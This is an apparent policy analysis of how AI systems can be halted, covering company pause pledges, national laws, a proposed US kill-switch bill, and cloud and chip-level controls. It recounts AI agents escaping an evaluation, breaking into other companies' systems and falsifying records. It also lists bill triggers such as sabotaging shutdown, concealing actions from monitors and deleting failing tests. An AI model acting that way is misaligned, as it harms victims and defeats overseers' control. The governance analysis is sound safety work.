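Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in August it paused its higher-risk training environments, although none of these commitments appears to have required it to. OpenAI had an explicit rule to halt development at the Critical level, but outsiders still disputed whether the July model had triggered it. Two cases are too few to show how much written pledges matter, but they suggest that a pledge's wording doesn't reliably predict what a company will do.

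The missing commitment to exercises may matter as much for readiness as the pause pledge. Anthropic may still run exercises, or describe them in the separate documents it keeps for regulators. But it also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. Under the old text, a reviewer could have asked for proof that the exercises took place, but the new text contains no such commitment to check.

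Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm, so the framework is a poor guide to the incidents OpenAI has actually had to stop. In August the company said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also promised to introduce safeguards earlier in development.

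Perez is right that leading companies' frameworks mostly govern whether a company may take its next step, but the claim that none provides for halting a model already running is too broad. Anthropic's policy before February provided for replacing a deployed model, though the claim is nearly true of the current policy. OpenAI's rule for Critical models would stop a training run in progress, but it does not itself require the company to withdraw a model from users. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does cover running activity, though the company announced it in a separate post.

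### No published halt drill

No frontier developer appears to have published the result of a halt drill. OpenAI has come closest by publishing figures for separate parts of a halt. Business Today reported that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Adding the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows for a decision and the 35 seconds Control Room takes to stop a model's output gives a halt in under 49 minutes. But these figures come from an incident, a policy and a description of what a system can do, and none shows that OpenAI has completed the whole sequence in that time. Leftover scripts and copied credentials could also keep the activity going after Control Room stops the model's output.

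A useful drill report would give the date, how much warning staff had, the size of the run, all seven measures in the first table, and the faults the company found. Companies may fear that these details would help attackers, or that an embarrassing result would discourage honest testing in future. They could publish the times and counts but show the faults only to an independent evaluator. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, and Perez notes that OpenAI committed to the arrangement. If those evaluators also chose the time of the drill, the company could not make special preparations for it.

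## What can governments order, and what must companies be able to do?

A government may order a halt even at a company that has never rehearsed one. Anthropic carried out a halt on a government's orders in June. Few laws provide for such orders, and most of those that do apply to products and services offered to customers, so they may not cover a training run or a model that a company uses only internally.

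### Europe's stop button and power of recall

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for stopping individual AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models they are built on. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must suspend that use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator.

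These two duties are law, but companies do not have to comply with them yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, Perez notes, no public authority will be able to press the button. A regulator that finds a system dangerous has to tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulator may allow up to 15 working days for this, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from a foothold to administrator access in less than 13 hours.

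Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a more direct power under Article 93, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that American legislators are still trying to create such an authority. The public can't tell whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject.

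The wording of Article 93 concerns a model's place on the market, so it fits the July attack poorly. OpenAI says the model driving the intrusion was an internal one that it never put on the market. According to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits it to withhold, withdraw or recall a model if the systemic risks, including people losing the ability to shut the model down, are not acceptable. But each signatory judges for itself whether its risks are acceptable.

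The Act also divides responsibility without specifying who should act first. Perez identifies four parties that can stop a high-risk system or its use: the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the national regulator. The Act specifies whom each must notify, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident is among the gravest or most widespread.

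A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still be running the model, but it only has to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and technical help. The duty to stop the system can therefore pass to a company that cannot switch off the model.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown". The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate one if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so a company that receives a request could lack the means to carry it out.

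Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and none is responsible for preparing to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not solve the problem. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation only after an investigation, and it mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research.

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national law he examined. Officials generally have to wait for an incident, but during a transition period, a risk of serious harm is enough for systems that were already running when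 the law took effect.

China's emergency provisions apply to services. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 cover human-like interactive AI. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must store the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators order it to stop the service. For a large company, that order matters far more than the fine regulators may add, which is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

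China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Non-binding guidelines from May 2026 add that providers should establish "emergency intervention mechanisms". Neither the rules nor the guidelines require a developer to be able to stop the model a service runs on.

Legal powers also depend on someone being ready to use them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information available by the end of August. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment. The share was equally low for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Actual readiness could be somewhat better, because governments may have unpublished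 emergency plans.

### What the laws leave out

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including national laws, international principles, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. He found a binding stopping requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's requirement is narrow. If a business customer alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but everyone else can go on using the system.

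The ratio of seven in 40 makes the law look weaker than it is, because 13 of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots and another 12 are international instruments, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which were never meant to be enforceable. Almost half of the remaining 15 contain a binding requirement. The content of the seven supports Perez's argument better than the ratio does. Only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law provide for stopping a system in operation, and only the EU Act's Article 93 applies to a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but neither lets an official stop the model.

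Perez also lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent. Each interruption leaves something running or unresolved.

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program, which may find another route |
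| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud provider | The possibility of restarting the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The agent's program and any actions in progress |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold, because export controls govern their purchase and not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs |

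No law in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several of these sites at once, and none covers the chips or the power supply. He proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at every site, an emergency power over infrastructure companies, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. A single agency with power over every site would still need working contacts at each company, an agreed order of operations, and some way to check the result.

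### An export order used as a kill switch

The US Commerce Department issued its June order to Anthropic without relying on a law about stopping AI. It has not published the letter or stated the legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 law. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation usually held before a new rule. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

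The legality of the order depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Model weights are the clearest case of an export, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights of Fable 5, so a control on weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including researchers who might have helped fix the problem.

The government could argue instead that some of the model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

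A third argument, that using a model over the internet is itself an export, is doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The government could take a leading model away from all its users, yet no published rule specified how dangerous a model must be, what evidence officials must produce, or how the developer could get the order lifted. He wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. A few days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had similarly argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against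 political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Export law also worked as a kill switch partly by accident. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans. Because the order restricted only who could have access, it would have been nearly useless against an agent misbehaving inside an American company's own data centre.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

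President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about a week before the letter. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The order itself therefore does not allow an official to halt a deployment, though the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls.

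The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage. Perez adds that the order divides AI security work among five senior officials, including the Secretaries of Homeland Security and the Treasury, without putting any of them in charge. If this is the order that officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour in June, it did not require the company to withdraw anything.

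The government can still influence companies by making requests. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government's testing body were voluntary. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary. It recommends internal controls and outside audits, but does not mention halting an AI system.

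### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July.

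The bill applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company operating it offers it to others (for example, through an API), and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

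The revenue test could exempt a new model in the year of its release, when its developer has the least experience of how it behaves in public. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would exempt it for 2026. If the test covers all of a company's large models together, the law would probably cover Anthropic because of its earlier models. The Secretary's first set of rules would need to settle which reading applies.

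A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers dangerous;
- shut the system down.

The list does not mention training runs, which SB 1047 expressly covered. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a graded response similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. The response could include slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure.

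### What would allow an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would qualify, provided they took place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
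3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The second condition requires a disaster, but the fourth can be met without any harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, yet few people would want the government to close a company's service over that. The main protection against such an order is the requirement that measures be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

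The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, but that finding would not have been enough by itself because it described what the model might be able to do.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable". It would preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its operation), notify users and operators where possible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. The EU Act does not require this confirmation. Confirmation would make a company less likely to overlook a running copy, as OpenAI did in July.

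A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress.

The text sets no expiry date for an order and does not say what the company must show before it can restart. Even a narrow Californian bill on companion chatbots, which failed to become law, set a condition for restarting. After a user's second sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have stayed silent until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do.

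### Reporting and penalties

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary could compel testimony and documents, and a similar power might have helped Congress over the summer. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI replied in September to two House Democrats' questions about the July attack, it did not give them the logs. An official deciding whether to stop a model would need evidence like those logs.

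A company that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it failed to comply with the bill's emergency provisions. The department would first have to give notice and offer a hearing. A company could escape liability for a minor violation or technical defect by correcting it within 30 days of discovery.

A model earning $500 million a year, the minimum for coverage, brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would easily exceed that revenue. A model earning $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, and its developer might prefer to pay the fine. The Attorney General could then ask a court to intervene, which would probably be a stronger threat.

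### Would it have covered the July attack?

News reports usually present the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, yet that attack may fall outside it.

| Test in the bill | Facts of the July attack | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing | The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models | Probably |
| Available to third parties | The main model was internal, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on release in July | Only for GPT-5.6 Sol |
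| At least $500 million in revenue the year before | Neither model was on the market in 2025 | Only if OpenAI's older models count |
| Outside structured testing | The attack began in an evaluation and spread to other organisations' systems | Disputed |
| A covered incident | Agents escaped their isolation and falsified some records | Probably, as a loss of control |

The dispute over testing is about whether an incident that reaches outside systems still counts as a test. OpenAI says the incident occurred during an internal evaluation, which would place it within the exclusion. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production systems. The incident might still qualify as "other structured testing", which the exclusion also covers but the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast lists whether the bill covers such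 incidents as an open question.

The draft's date may explain the poor fit. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. The drafters are very unlikely to have had the incident in mind when they wrote that version, though the incident gave the sponsors a powerful example when they introduced the bill. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single event.

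Even if the bill had been law and had applied, it would not have ended the break-in, because OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July. In the following days, an order could have required OpenAI to stop every copy of the model, and government auditors might have found the remaining checkpoint before OpenAI did on 29 July.

Congress could close most of the gap by amending the bill to limit the exclusion to activity that stays inside the test environment and to cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. Covering internal models would also help the bill address the risks of automated AI research, which a company can conduct without selling the model to anyone.

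The bill would not clearly have authorised the June order either. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in what may count as a structured test, and the evidence was about what people could make the model do. Officials would have needed another legal basis unless they could show that the model had pursued an unintended goal of its own.

### Where the bill stands

By late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

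The bill's prospects have improved. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party thinks AI's rapid growth demands action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so the bill would need either the President's agreement or more Republican votes.

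Other bills may overtake Lieu's. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal that would require AI companies to hold federal charters and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on testing and auditing, that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Officials could use that power before an incident occurs, unlike the power in Lieu's bill.

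The bills also differ on whether federal rules should replace state ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers, while Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu also wants federal law to set only a minimum. A federal minimum could leave states free to require more, such as shorter reporting deadlines.

### Objections to a government shutdown power

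Adam Thierer warns of a "false baseline of safety." One reply is that companies now promise very little in their own frameworks. A company could still choose to go beyond the legal minimum.

Thierer is right, however, that a company could satisfy the bill on paper. It would have to "maintain a technical capability", but the bill doesn't require it to test that capability, and the government's mandatory check comes only after an emergency order. The Secretary could use the annual rules to require unannounced drills timed by an outsider.

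Some people also worry that a kill switch would give attackers a new target, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down services that hospitals or banks rely on. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not create a universal switch or give the government direct access to developers' servers. The company would carry out the order itself, using the kind of controls it already needs to withdraw a model.

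That answers most of the worry, but an attacker might still send a forged order. The threat of a large daily fine would pressure the company to obey before checking that the order was real. The government and the company would need an agreed way to authenticate an order, such as a call back to a known number, but the bill does not provide for one. Controls built into chips would carry a greater risk, since a single flaw might affect machines at many companies.

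One objection to a shutdown power is that a hostile administration might use it to punish a company it disliked. The events of June made this objection harder to answer. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

Supporters can answer that officials already have such a power under export law, which has no defined triggers, duty to report to Congress or set procedure for appeal. The bill would add all three, but it would leave the export power in place, so an administration could choose whichever route was easier. The bill's loss-of-control trigger is also broad, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring a written statement of the evidence, an assessment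 by independent experts, and an expiry date after which only a court could extend the order. In an emergency, the assessment could follow the order by a few days.

Thierer also doubts that officials would act fast enough, and the 15-day reporting deadline supports his view. If it had applied in July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report an attack that it traced on 20 July. Officials can act faster when someone warns them. In June, the written order came about a day after Amazon's warning. Even that delay would have given the July agents time to take over several clusters.

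MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill for both the shutdown capability and the federal power to require its use. A company's own staff could use that capability within minutes without waiting for a federal order, so the bill's supporters do not need to show that officials would be faster than an agent. The government would step in when a company refuses or cannot decide. For that to work, officials must be able to reach, at any hour, someone with the authority to order a shutdown, but the bill does not require companies to keep such a person on call.

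## Can a halt reach beyond one company?

If a government stops only one company, that company's rivals can continue, as OpenAI's could when it paused training in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

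A developer also may not control everything it needs to stop, because its models often run on a cloud provider's machines. An incident can spread to other companies too. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies in July, Hugging Face and the cloud-computing company Modal Labs. If an agent rents a machine abroad, the authorities in its developer's country may have no power over that machine.

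### What a cloud provider can stop

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, cut the customer's supply of accelerators or refuse to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, and classes such controls as deployable now because providers already use them. A provider can probably act within minutes once someone decides it should.

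To enforce a halt, a cloud provider first has to know which account to close. Billing records show how many chips a customer is using, of what type and for how long. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, many alarms could be false if few jobs are AI training, which would make the classifiers less useful for enforcing a halt. If one large job in 20 is AI training and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of jobs of either kind, then among 1,000 large jobs it would flag about 48 of the 50 training runs and about 48 of the 950 others, so half of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

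A customer can also spread its work over several providers or move it to a country with looser rules. A cloud provider can't control machines that a developer owns, so stopping those takes the developer's cooperation or a government order.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

A government can enforce such an order only if it knows where the machines are. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, list the measures governments would need for a coordinated worldwide halt to dangerous AI, and grade each by technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has a working prototype.

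Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres both rate high. Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres rates medium, and chips that securely report their own location rate low. Ansari is more optimistic about location reporting, at least for a software version. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but not what the chip was computing.

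To find that out, governments could station inspectors or install cameras at large data centres, which Barnett and colleagues also rate as high. Power use is a cruder signal, because a training run draws a lot of power for weeks but a climate simulation can too. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Restricting training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. For those, governments would have to restrict inference, which is harder to police because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Barnett and colleagues suggest developing chips that can run models but cannot efficiently train them, so that people could keep using existing AI systems during a halt on new ones. They rate this as medium.

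They also consider measures beyond hardware. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so these measures include banning some research and tracking where key researchers are and who employs them. They give the tracking a high rating, but only for the technology. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development, and many countries would struggle to reconcile surveillance of scientists with their laws.

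### Chips that need permission to run

A government could instead require chip makers to build a halt mechanism into their chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes an early version of this idea. As Ansari describes such schemes, a secure processor on the chip holds a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops.

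Petrie (2025) describes a more detailed design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block controls an operation the chip cannot work without.

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and returns it.
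3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence because each licence matches only one random number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

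Petrie calls this a dead man's switch because the chip stops unless someone keeps approving it. He chose it over a remote "off" command because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

However, it would be a slow way to stop chips in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down chips in legitimate use. If a licence lasts three days, a chip can keep running for up to three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July needed only a fraction of that time. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

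The design is better suited to keeping a halt in place. A block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so machines that an operator switches off cannot resume work without new licences. The authoriser could withhold these licences until the developer met its restart conditions. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have met such conditions.

On-chip controls could not help soon. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would take effect between mid-2032 and early 2035.

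Rapid growth in the number of chips could shorten the second stage, but many unlocked chips would remain. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If growth continued at that rate and every chip made from a certain date had a lock, locked chips would provide nine-tenths of the total two years later. The unlocked tenth would still equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began, which was enough to train the best models of that time.

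### The Compute Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a faster way to introduce licences as part of their Compute Pause Button. The "button" is a combination of technical limits on chips, a registry of who owns them, and export and production controls, intended to prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing.

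Under "offline licensing", a regulator would give each chip a computing budget, and the owner would have to apply for more when it ran out. Chip makers could add this to existing chips through a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software). Intel already sells a service that unlocks features on its processors in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the update to need less than a year of research, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development. Both can be right, since a firmware lock might hold back a company that wants to obey the law long before anyone has a lock that can withstand a hostile government.

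The table compares these controls with the simpler ones. The stopping times for cloud accounts and data centres are rough estimates.

| Control | Readiness | When it takes effect | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | In use | Within minutes of a decision | Cloud provider |
| Shutting down a monitored data centre | No technological hurdle | Minutes to hours, depending on the grid | Government and site operator |
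| Licences in firmware | Within a year | When the chip's budget or licence runs out | National regulator or treaty body |
| Licences in security blocks | Five and a half to eight years, including the spread of new chips | Up to several days | Undecided, perhaps regulators or a group of countries |
| Tamper-proof computing cap | Several years of research | When a run reaches the cap | International or multilateral body |
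| Limits on linking chips together | Under a year for data-centre equipment, longer for chips | Before a large run can start | Regulators, through chip makers and data centres |
| Encrypted weights that only approved chips can run | One to five years | Before anyone can release the model | Whoever holds the decryption keys |

Only the first two controls could stop an incident within hours. The others mainly limit what a developer can train or release, so they would do little about an agent already misbehaving on approved chips.

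### If a system has already spread

Barnett and colleagues discuss emergencies in an appendix. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a rogue AI that is running in a few known data centres. The authorities would trace it, for example through its internet address, and have the sites switched off. But an address is useful only if the investigator can quickly reach someone who knows what is running there, as Hugging Face's experience in July showed.

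Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and freelancing sites verify that their customers are real people, to slow a rogue system's spread. These checks would also make it harder for human criminals to open false accounts, so companies have a reason to introduce them anyway. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would also need circuit breakers to stop an AI failure in one place from causing others.

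A system running on large numbers of personal computers would be much harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues say finding every copy might be impossible. The last resorts they list are shutting down parts of the electricity grid, destroying electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons, but they don't know whether any of these would work. A blackout would also disable hospitals and the phones and computers of the people responding. These problems are a strong reason to spend money on catching an incident while it is still confined to a few data centres.

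### Planning a joint response

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, covers how governments and companies could respond together. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Companies' safety frameworks also lacked clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

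One proposal for detecting incidents sooner is for governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. The proposal also includes standard tests, wider sharing of information and tracking of computing resources. Developers do most of the testing themselves, few outsiders check the results, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

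For escalation, they recommend that developers write clear protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments protect whistleblowers, coordinate with other countries and consider making incident reports mandatory. For containment, they want developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures and governments to help protect model weights from theft. They warn that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

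RAND published these recommendations on 30 July 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke on 17 July 2026, but OpenAI did not recognise its server's address in Hugging Face's records until three days later. If the companies had already agreed on an emergency channel for comparing technical evidence, OpenAI might have recognised the address the day they first spoke.

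### Why companies underinvest in joint response

Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic explanation for the lack of such arrangements. A company that prepares for a joint response bears the full burden of staff time, slower development and idle capacity, while the benefits go to everyone.

Suppose five companies could each spend $3 million on preparing for joint emergencies, and each company's spending would prevent $10 million of losses that the five would otherwise share equally. A company acting alone would spend $3 million to save itself $2 million, so it would not spend the money. If all five spent it, each would pay $3 million and avoid $10 million of losses. In reality, much of the harm would fall on the public, which makes the companies' incentive even weaker.

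Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty about other companies' plans makes the problem worse. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players invested far less in preventing a disaster when they did not know where the danger threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

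One proposal is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could reward good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and companies might post a bond that they would lose if their trigger occurred and they did nothing.

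In a scenario like the July attack, the registry might show that Hugging Face expected the attacker's developer to come forward, while the developer expected the victim to call. Mengesha says a basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, and that it could begin in one country or among a few companies.

He also recognises that companies might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or treat filing one as enough preparation. The exercises would expose some of these problems. The bond is harder to make work because someone has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. Outsiders still disagree about whether OpenAI's July model met the company's own Critical threshold.

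### An off switch before a decision to use it

MIRI wants governments to prepare for a much larger halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an international "off switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements for halting dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states, would control it. The switch would have several levels, so the authority could stop one kind of activity briefly or all frontier development for decades.

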